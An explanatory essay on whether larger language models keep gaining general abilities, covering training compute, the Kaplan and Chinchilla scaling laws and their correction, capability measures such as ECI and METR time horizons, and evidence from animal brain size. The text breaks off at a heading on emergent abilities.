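# Do larger AI models keep gaining new general abilities? Scale compared with inference-time methods and smaller models

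## What does it mean to scale a model, and what do scaling laws predict?

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Up to 2023, each new generation of these models took far more computation to train than the one before and could do things its predecessor could not. Many people in the field concluded that the increase in size caused the new abilities. People now disagree about whether it still does. One side holds that larger models, trained with more computation, keep getting better at all kinds of tasks. The other side attributes most recent gains to computation spent on each answer and to smaller models with better training.

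Developers therefore have three ways to get a better model. They can use more training compute, the arithmetic needed to produce the model. They can use more inference-time compute, the arithmetic a finished model performs to produce an answer, by letting it reason longer, try repeatedly or search among candidate answers. Or they can train a smaller model better, for instance on more text, cleaner text or the outputs of a larger model. A company that releases a new model has usually done some of all three, but it seldom publishes the proportions, so outsiders have to rely on estimates.

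### Parameters, tokens and compute

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text the model reads and writes.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, this produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025)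 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, pre-training took about 100 times more compute than post-training for most models until about September 2024. Pre-training compute is therefore nearly all of the training compute for those older models.

Pre-training reduces a model's loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that typically gives the correct token a one-in-seven chance has a loss of about 1.95.

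Compute comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that almost everyone still uses:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass through the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4N more, bringing the total to 6N per token. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, chiefly the computation that relates each token to the ones before it. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

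Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which the network contains many parallel blocks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has far more total parameters than active ones, and only the active ones count towards N in the formula. According to the reference page *MAI-1*, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters in total but picks 8 of its 512 experts for each token, and so uses only 35 billion parameters at a time. Estimating a model's compute from its total parameter count can therefore give a figure nearly thirty times too high.

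GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, is the yardstick for most of the argument about scale, and OpenAI has never published its size. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, reported more than a trillion parameters, of which each token uses only some. A leak from the same month, which the tracking page *GPT-4* preserves, put the total at 1.8 trillion and the training text at 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* combines the token count with a reported 280 billion active parameters:

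6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same essay also gets 2 × 10²⁵ from a second calculation, based on reports that OpenAI ran 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for three months at a third of their peak speed. Both sets of inputs are unconfirmed and may come from the same leak, so the agreement provides less support than it seems to, but no better public figure exists.

By these numbers, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3. OpenAI had aimed for 100 times, according to Patel and Wong. Epoch AI says each whole-number GPT has historically used about 100 times the compute of the one before, except GPT-5. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, forecasters therefore used "GPT-5-class" to mean a model with about 100 times GPT-4's training compute, or some 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All of these figures count only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

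### The laws of 2020

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many small training runs and then extend to runs too expensive to try out first. They give developers some idea of the return before they spend a hundred times more on a training run.

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that the loss followed power laws. Multiplying the parameters, the data or the compute by a given factor reduced the loss by a fixed proportion, whatever the starting point. For parameters the formula was L = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N₀ is a fitted constant, so doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, optimally spent, so 100 times more compute would lower the loss by about a fifth. The trends held over many orders of magnitude. With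 the number of parameters fixed, making the network much deeper and narrower, or the reverse, changed the loss by only a few percent.

The paper's results on other kinds of text matter more for the dispute about general ability. The team trained the models on one collection of web pages, but also measured their loss on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia. Loss was slightly higher on these sources than on the web pages, by a nearly constant amount, and fell in parallel as the models grew, so better prediction of the training text carried over to text the models had never trained on.

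The paper also recommended how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times more compute should train a network about five times larger on only about twice as much text. They favored size even though the exponents for loss show that data lowers it faster than parameters do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger network needs fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach any given loss, so increasing size is the better use of compute when compute is the only limit. Developers followed the recommendation. Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, had 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

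### Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so the earlier advice was wrong. The finding came from training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

They traced the disagreement to two features of the earlier experiments. First, Kaplan and colleagues had used a learning-rate schedule of the same length for every model. The learning rate controls how much each parameter changes per update, and it normally shrinks towards the end of a run. A loss measured partway through the schedule, while the rate was still high, was therefore worse than a run planned for that length would have reached. Second, many of the earlier networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly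 as models grow.

Three separate methods led Hoffmann and colleagues to nearly the same answer. They fixed the size and varied the number of tokens. They fixed the compute, at nine different budgets, and varied the size; at each budget the losses traced a valley, and its floor marked the best size. And they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the added loss from using a finite network, and the third is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. Only the last two, which together make up the reducible loss, can shrink.

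DeepMind tested the theory with a single large run. It used the same amount of compute as it had for Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, and was cheaper to run. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the standard meaning of "compute-optimal", though Patel and Wong argued a year later that developers should train any model with many users well past that ratio to reduce the cost of running it.

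The formula had a flaw that took two years to surface. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the fit without the original data, by reconstructing 240 usable training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The published formula did not fit these runs. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself pointed to 20. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed the main cause, which was that their fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. This made the result small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule too early. Rounding in the published constants made the fit worse.

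| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α (exponent for parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β (exponent for tokens) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

With the corrected constants, all three methods agree, which strengthens the case for equal scaling. The estimate of B is still imprecise, though, with a standard error of about 1,300, more than half its value.

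### What has changed since

The Chinchilla formula is still widely used. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), for example, builds on the same fitting procedure, which tries 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result. But the advice people draw from the formula has changed, and there is some doubt about how far the formula applies.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies to dense networks, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts needs more text for each active parameter. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter for a network that uses one part in 32. That is six times its value for a dense network, which implies a dense ratio of 40, double the Chinchilla ratio. It reports even higher ratios for two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which have 37 and 30 billion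 active parameters. Each was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 400 to 500 per active parameter. The discussion also estimates that their sparsity has the same effect as about twice the compute. These are an informed outsider's estimates and no laboratory has confirmed them, but it is not controversial that a mixture of experts needs more tokens per active parameter than a dense network.

The ratio may also depend on the quality of the text and on the compute budget. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend in the best model size bent downwards at their highest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating that size. The experiments behind their fit used at most about 10²² FLOP, and a model of GPT-4's scale takes more than a thousand times as much.

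*Skaling* (2026) tests how well Chinchilla's formula predicts the loss of larger training runs. It compares the formula with a rival that keeps Chinchilla's separate exponents but lets the two penalties interact, as they did in the 2020 formula. The researchers fitted both to part of a published set of training runs and predicted the rest. For models with more parameters than any in the fit, the rival's error was about a third of Chinchilla's. For runs with both more parameters and more tokens, the two formulas had nearly equal errors when fitted to the full grid of smaller runs, and a modified Chinchilla fit beat both. When they were fitted to only a narrow slice of that grid, Chinchilla's error on those larger runs was six times the rival's. The exact loss of a much larger model is therefore quite uncertain, though no result here suggests that the loss stops falling.

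### What a hundredfold increase buys

Suppose a developer has 100 times more compute, a step of one whole GPT number, and uses it to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens. In the corrected formula, the parameter penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.348, to 45% of its old value, and the token penalty by 10^0.366, to 43%. The reducible loss, which is the part that training can remove, falls to about 44% of its old value, or to 50% with the original constants.

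Here is the calculation in full with the corrected constants, starting from Chinchilla itself and taking the step twice.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 6 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.030 | 1.848 |

The fourth column supports an optimistic view of scaling. Each step removes the same share of the remaining error, with no sign of a limit, and a developer can budget for it in advance. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is very nearly a straight line. When people say that scaling "works", they mean this steady, predictable improvement.

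A sceptic would point to the last column. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by under 5%, which raises the typical probability the model gives the right next token from 14% to 15%. The second increase takes 100 times more compute than the first and lowers the loss by less than half as much, so each extra FLOP reduces the loss by less than a two-hundredth of what it did before. It also requires 140 trillion tokens, and the supply of good text is limited.

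Both readings describe the same curve correctly, and the disagreement is about how much a small drop in loss matters. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher's size and token count and 1.974 for Chinchilla's, a gap of just over 1%. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. The comparison is not clean, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training) and a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens. But it is a reason to doubt that a few hundredths of a point of loss are negligible. Every competent model gets most tokens right, so the remaining improvement may be in the rare places where predicting the next word depends on having followed an argument. A sceptic can fairly reply that this is a guess about where the gains fall, and that nothing in the formula supports it.

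### From loss to ability

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all tokens, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. A model with lower loss can still do worse on some tasks. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of a large test collection, yet it scored lower in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Some abilities may also be absent in small models and appear only in large ones, without any sudden change in the loss curve. This is called emergence. Post-training also changes what a model can do, although it does not aim to lower loss on ordinary text.

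Testing whether larger models are more capable therefore requires a measure of capability. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a score) work poorly over long periods. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. Much of the later evidence uses two measures designed to stay useful for longer.

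The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who took different tests. Every model gets a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and the expected score is an S-shaped function of the gap, 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary; an Epoch researcher explained in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the institute chose to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150. *General capability—and capabilities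 generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step depends on the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so ten points at the top of the scale need not be the same amount of ability as ten points lower down. A single axis also can't properly represent tasks that are trivial for people but hard for AI systems, a problem that *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to address by giving each model four abilities. And a model can score high on benchmarks without being good at a job. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it sets for employees.

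The second measure, the 50% time horizon, has a more natural unit. It was introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and is reported by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI system on every task several times and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance on each two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always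 succeeds on a third of the tasks of about that length, always fails on a third, and succeeds only on some attempts at the rest. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is seldom true of paid work, and METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the output as a whole. Human time is also an imperfect stand-in for difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis, finds that it is a good guide overall, but that its relationship to difficulty has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The most pressing problem is the shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the suite nearly saturated. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, and the strongest models of 2026 have reached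 that range.

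## Does brain size in animals show that scale alone raises intelligence?

Since scaling laws leave open which abilities a lower loss will bring, people who expect larger models to become more capable across the board often point to animals. Evolution has built brains of very different sizes, and humans, whose brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, are far more capable than chimpanzees. The argument goes like this:

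1. Across animals, larger brains go with greater mechanical intelligence, meaning the raw ability to process and combine information, as distinct from knowledge, training and goals.
2. The human brain is an enlarged primate brain with no major new design.
3. So size did the work.
4. Artificial networks are like brains in the relevant respect, so enlarging them should make them more intelligent too.

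Biologists have tested the claims about animals and the human brain, with mixed results. The conclusion that size alone made people more intelligent than apes also requires that nothing else important changed between them. The comparison with artificial networks needs separate evidence.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

The best-known form of the argument is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote in the months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, yet it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, but it was 117 times larger. Gwern concluded that size, data and compute could produce abilities that most researchers thought would require special architectures.

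His "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once developers have an architecture that works on many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger networks, and that more sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. He wrote that powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. He attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which scale is necessary but researchers must still invent the right algorithms to scale. He thought DeepMind's researchers were trying to find the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain and then enlarge the parts.

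Brains are only a small part of the essay, which rests mostly on an argument about prediction. In Gwern's example, a network predicts text one character at a time, and its error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. He described the network's progress roughly as follows, with numbers he meant only as illustrations.

| Error (bits per character) | What the network has learned |
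|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Word order that makes a meaningful sentence |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as people know when they do the same task |

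The gap between the last two rows consists of errors that are rare and add little to the average, but correcting them requires an understanding of causes, other minds or the thread of an argument. For example, a sentence might say that Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A network that always gets such pronouns right has an average error less than 0.02 bits lower than one that picks "he" or "she" at random, because pronouns make up so little of the text. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers the average error by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern argued that once a network has learned the easy patterns, it can only improve its predictions by acquiring this kind of understanding. General abilities would then emerge without anyone aiming for them.

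In Gwern's account, a large network contains a vast number of smaller ones that compete to fit the data, some by memorising sums and others by learning to add. Memorised sums are quick to learn and work well early in training. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise, and a lookup table big enough to hold them would take up more of the network than a procedure for addition. The network therefore learns the procedure if it has enough data, parameters and training, and otherwise relies on memorised sums.

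Gwern himself raised the main objection. The argument shows that a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but not that any affordable training run would get close to one. The network might need more text than exists, or it might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. The second possibility is a real gap in the argument, because memorising one more obscure fact also lowers the loss. He wrote that the thesis had always felt too much like a magic trick, but that GPT-3 changed his mind. He knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers, and he did not claim to know which new abilities a larger model would have. Extending the curves by eye, he did expect models to beat many existing benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. He also calculated, in an extrapolation he called irresponsible, that matching humans at predicting text would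 take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That is about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or some 350 times what forecasters meant by a GPT-5-class model.

### Do animals with larger brains do better on tests?

For decades, biologists were reluctant to compare animals' intelligence by brain weight, because large animals have large brains whether or not they are intelligent. They preferred the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. In the usual formula, the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 × P^0.667, where P is body mass in grams. A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of about 195 grams and an actual brain mass of about 1,350 grams, for an EQ of about 7. The scaling argument depends on absolute brain size being what matters, because a language model has no body to correct for.

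Among primates, absolute brain size does seem to predict cognitive ability better than brain size relative to body size. Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007), in *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability...*, reached this conclusion by comparing brain measurements with an estimate of general ability drawn from many laboratory tests. Evidence that such a general ability exists supports the argument. According to Fernandes (2020), species that do well on one kind of laboratory test tend to do well on others, and the resulting ranking agrees with field reports of tool use, deception and social learning. But Deaner's sample was small, and he said in a Grand Valley State University news item that the team had too few species to settle how far to correct for body size. A review, *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and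 mammals*, also lists primate studies whose results favor the opposite conclusion.

MacLean and colleagues (2014) tried the same thing on a larger scale, with 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes their two tasks. In one, the animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to resist searching the old place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to reach around the side of a transparent one instead of grabbing straight at the food it could see. Absolute brain volume best predicted success.

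That result looks less general when the animal groups are analysed separately. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, a 2025 re-analysis, found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the moved-food task. Among the other mammals, brain size had no detectable relation to the score (p = 0.71). *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) reports that birds do show the relation on the cylinder task. The tasks also test whether an animal can hold back a reach, which is one of the easier forms of self-control and much less demanding than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

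Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) provide the most careful recent evidence in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*. They used memory test results from 421 animals of 41 primate species. Each animal had to remember for up to 30 seconds which of three cups hid a reward. The project that collected the results had found no relation between the scores and any of 11 features of the animals' lives, such as diet and group size. Brain mass did predict the scores, but EQ (brain size relative to that expected for body size) did not. They estimate that a species with ten times the brain mass chose correctly about 25 percentage points more often.

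Across all 41 species, that link was weak and no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. It grew stronger each time the researchers dropped the species with the fewest tested animals, and the fit was nearly perfect for the 11 species with at least ten. This would be expected if small samples had obscured a real relationship, although 11 species are not many. Larger-brained species also did better when there was no delay, and their advantage did not widen as the delay grew, so it was apparently not limited to memory.

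Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave 140 zoo carnivores from 39 species a steel mesh box with food inside, scaled to each animal's size. Forty-nine animals opened it, including 9 of the 13 bears. None of the 5 mongooses succeeded. Brain size relative to body mass predicted success (p = 0.013), but absolute brain size alone did not (p = 0.14). Broad comparisons can also hide differences between close relatives. *Big Cat Coalitions* cites a similar experiment in which lions did better than leopards and tigers, which the researchers attributed to the lions' social life.

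Animals with larger brains tend to score better, most clearly among primates. But the best measure of brain size varies between groups, and animals also differ in their paws, patience and interest in the food. Researchers can't enlarge an animal's brain while holding everything else constant, so they can't isolate the effect of brain size.

### Elephants, whales and crows

The best-known exception is the elephant, whose brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three to four times as much as a human's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. Ranking animals by EQ avoids placing the elephant above humans, but the African elephant's score of only 1.3 wrongly puts it level with a squirrel. EQ also fails to explain how capuchin monkeys and gorillas compare in ability, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes.

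Part of the answer may be that a large body needs more brain to run it. Deaner called this "neural traffic" and thought it justified correcting for body size, but by less than EQ does. Another part may be where the neurons are. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates their number by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but almost all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Its cortex, the outer layer that does most of what people call thinking, has under 6 billion, against about 16 billion in humans.

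Counting neurons in the cortex therefore ranks humans above elephants again, but it may also rank long-finned pilot whales above humans. One estimate gives these whales about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, more than twice the human figure. A defender of the neuron count could question the estimate's method, which differs from Herculano-Houzel's, or reply that pilot whales may be cleverer than anyone has shown, since they are very hard to test. Either reply could be right, but neither is evidence for the neuron count as a measure of intelligence.

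Dogs and bears show that, within one order of mammals, a larger brain can have fewer cortical neurons. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a golden retriever has more cortical neurons than an African lion or a brown bear, even though the larger animals' cortex has up to three times the mass. Yet the bears did best at the puzzle box, and only 6 of the 25 wild members of the dog family opened it. These results give little support to neuron count as a predictor of problem-solving, though strength and dexterity may explain them.

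A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, yet *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* reports that all three birds match the apes at resisting the impulse to reach. Crows and parrots pack their neurons so densely that the forebrain of a large parrot or raven has as many as that of some monkeys with much heavier brains. They still have fewer than apes, but the difference is smaller than brain weight suggests. Among birds, a larger brain still seems to help. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild and brain size in passerines* (2024) found that perching birds with larger brains, in absolute terms or relative to body size, solved more problems.

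The problem with these revisions is that defenders of scale propose each one after finding an exception. They replace brain mass with the total number of neurons, and then with the number in the cortex. The revisions may well be correct, but they make design part of the explanation, because a brain's design includes how densely its neurons are packed and where they sit. Good design lets a raven do what an ape does with a much larger brain.

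### Is the human brain just a larger primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts are the best evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. In most mammals, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons and a more than proportional increase in glia, the cells that support them. A brain with ten times the neurons is therefore much more than ten times the size. In primates, the density of neurons stays about the same as brains grow, and glia increase only in proportion to neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number that the primate rule predicts for its mass.

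The human frontal cortex has more glia per neuron than that of other primates. MindBlog's *does absolute brain size matter* (2006) summarises work by Sherwood and colleagues, who found that this difference is what would be expected from enlarging a primate brain to human size, so it need not be a special human feature.

Neuron counts don't measure how the neurons are connected, though. The bundle of fibres that links the brain's main language areas reaches further in humans than in chimpanzees. Human brains also take much longer to mature, which gives them more time to learn while they are still easy to change. Nor did the brain enlarge evenly. Van Schaik and colleagues mention that the cerebellum grew disproportionately early in the evolution of apes. None of these differences is a new organ, so they are all compatible with the claim of "no major new design". But a small change in wiring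 or in the length of training could have a large effect on ability without changing the number of neurons.

The primate rule counts against the idea that size alone raises intelligence. Primates became more intelligent than other mammals because their brains lose less neuron density as they grow, and size then determined how intelligent each primate species became. This suggests that in artificial networks, too, architecture and training method determine how ability rises with scale, and scale determines how far a given model gets.

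### Brain size among people

People with larger brains are only slightly cleverer on average, which is less than we would expect if size were so important. Large brain-scan studies put the correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores at a little over 0.2, so volume accounts for about a twentieth of the variation. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet Deaner pointed out that the sexes do not differ consistently in IQ.

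In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Beren Millidge asks why some people make discoveries while others struggle with simple problems, when human brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two. In the 2020 scaling law, doubling a network's parameters reduces its loss by about 5%, so if brains behave similarly, people should all be nearly equal in ability. Millidge considered several explanations and favoured a combination of two. First, near the human level, a very small reduction in loss may bring many new tasks within reach. Second, people may carry harmful mutations that make their neurons noisier, so that each person falls short, by a different amount, of what a brain of that size could do. Noise would disrupt a long chain of reasoning much more than it would disrupt recognising a face.

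A commenter on the essay pointed out that enlarging a neural network changes one setting while everything else stays fixed. Comparing two people is more like comparing two training runs with randomly altered settings, on chips that sometimes multiply wrongly. Averaging over a whole species removes most of that noise, so brain size can matter a great deal between species even if its effect is hard to see within one.

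This is a good defence, and I think it keeps the weak correlation from being a refutation. But if noise and fine wiring can make two people with the same brain volume differ so widely in intelligence, they may also differ systematically between chimpanzees and humans. Brain enlargement would then explain only part of the difference in intelligence between the two species.

### Language and culture

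The strongest rival explanation for human intelligence is that it comes mostly from what people learn from each other. Human brains reached about their present size a few hundred thousand years ago, and for nearly all the time since, people lived by hunting and gathering with simple tools. Farming, writing, mathematics and engines came in the last 10,000 years or so, as the knowledge each person could inherit grew but brain size did not. On this view, a human alone from birth would be a fairly unremarkable ape, and people are more capable than other apes mainly because language lets each person learn from thousands of others.

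Defenders of the brain-size explanation reply that only humans have reached this level of ability. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, with the same surroundings as a human child, have learned some signs, but none has learned a full language or passed on a growing body of knowledge to its young. The defenders conclude that some difference in the brain had to come first. Brain size and learned skills can also reinforce each other. Cooking, for example, is a learned skill that makes food easier to digest. This leaves more energy for a larger brain, which can learn more skills.

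The reply shows that culture required some change in the brain, but not that the change was in size. A modest change in wiring that made language possible would fit the same facts.

The disagreement matters for AI because language models already learn from much of human culture through the text they train on. If access to accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, then making a model larger won't produce a similar jump, and further gains depend more on new things to learn from. If brain size instead limited how much each species could learn, a larger model should learn more from the same text. Gwern's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 favours the second possibility, since both learned from web text but only GPT-3, the larger model, became good at learning from examples in its prompt. However, GPT-3 also trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate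 the effect of size.

### From synapses to parameters

Comparisons of brains with neural networks usually match parameters with synapses, the connections between neurons, because learning adjusts both. Estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, so the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex have roughly 16 trillion to 160 trillion synapses. GPT-4 is rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, which would be between a ninth and a ninetieth of that number.

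Even with a precise synapse count, nobody would know how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. A synapse is worth less than a parameter in that it is noisy and probably stores only a few bits, but it also has several adjustable properties, including how fast it recovers after use, that raise its value. The brain may also use its connections less efficiently, because a synapse seems to adjust using only local signals, while training algorithms for artificial networks adjust every parameter according to its effect on the final error.

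Brains and language models differ most in how much data they learn from. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10 billion words. The leaked figure for GPT-4 is 13 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much. A network with 16 trillion parameters should train on 320 trillion tokens, by Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. People also learn from other sources, above all from sight and from trying things and seeing what happens, but the brain is evidently nowhere near the compute-optimal ratio for language models. Either it learns far more from each example or it follows a different scaling law.

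Animal brains also evolved under very different constraints from those AI developers face. A brain needs food, and the human one uses about a fifth of the body's energy. It has to stay cool and fit through the birth canal. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size in carnivorans* explains relative brain size in carnivores as a trade-off between cognitive advantages and the energy that brain tissue uses. Natural selection therefore stops favoring larger brains when the extra food would do more good elsewhere in the body, which can happen long before more neurons stop being useful.

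The analogy with animal brains supports the idea that increasing size can raise general ability. Among animals that share a basic design, those with larger brains tend to do better on a range of tasks, and the human brain seems similar enough to those of its relatives that size probably played a role in human intelligence. Anyone who claims that enlarging a network could never produce general ability has to explain why something similar apparently helped in primates.

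Animal brain sizes don't show how much intelligence a given increase in scale adds. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, while GPT-3 had 117 times the parameters of GPT-2. In the 2020 scaling law, tripling the parameters reduces the loss by only 8%. Either brains gain far more from an increase in size than networks do, an 8% reduction in loss brings a much larger gain in ability than it appears to, or something besides size changed as humans evolved. The animal evidence cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which imply very different gains from the next hundredfold increase in compute.

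Comparisons between animals also cannot show whether intelligence stops rising beyond some brain size. Energy demands and the constraints of childbirth are enough to explain why human brains stopped growing, so their present size is not evidence that larger ones would be useless. But no living primate has a larger brain than ours, and the larger brains of elephants and whales are organized differently, so there are no data on what further growth would do to a brain like ours.

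## Do new abilities appear as models grow, and can they be foreseen?

Developers often build larger versions of a language model and test them. Sometimes the larger model can do things that nobody trained it to do. The best-known case, which impressed Gwern, is that GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at learning from examples in its prompt. A user might write three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and the model supplies the French. This "few-shot prompting" became a standard way to use language models.

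If making models larger produced one ability that nobody had planned, it might produce others. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps in ability are real and whether they can be predicted.

### Tasks that stay at chance and then take off

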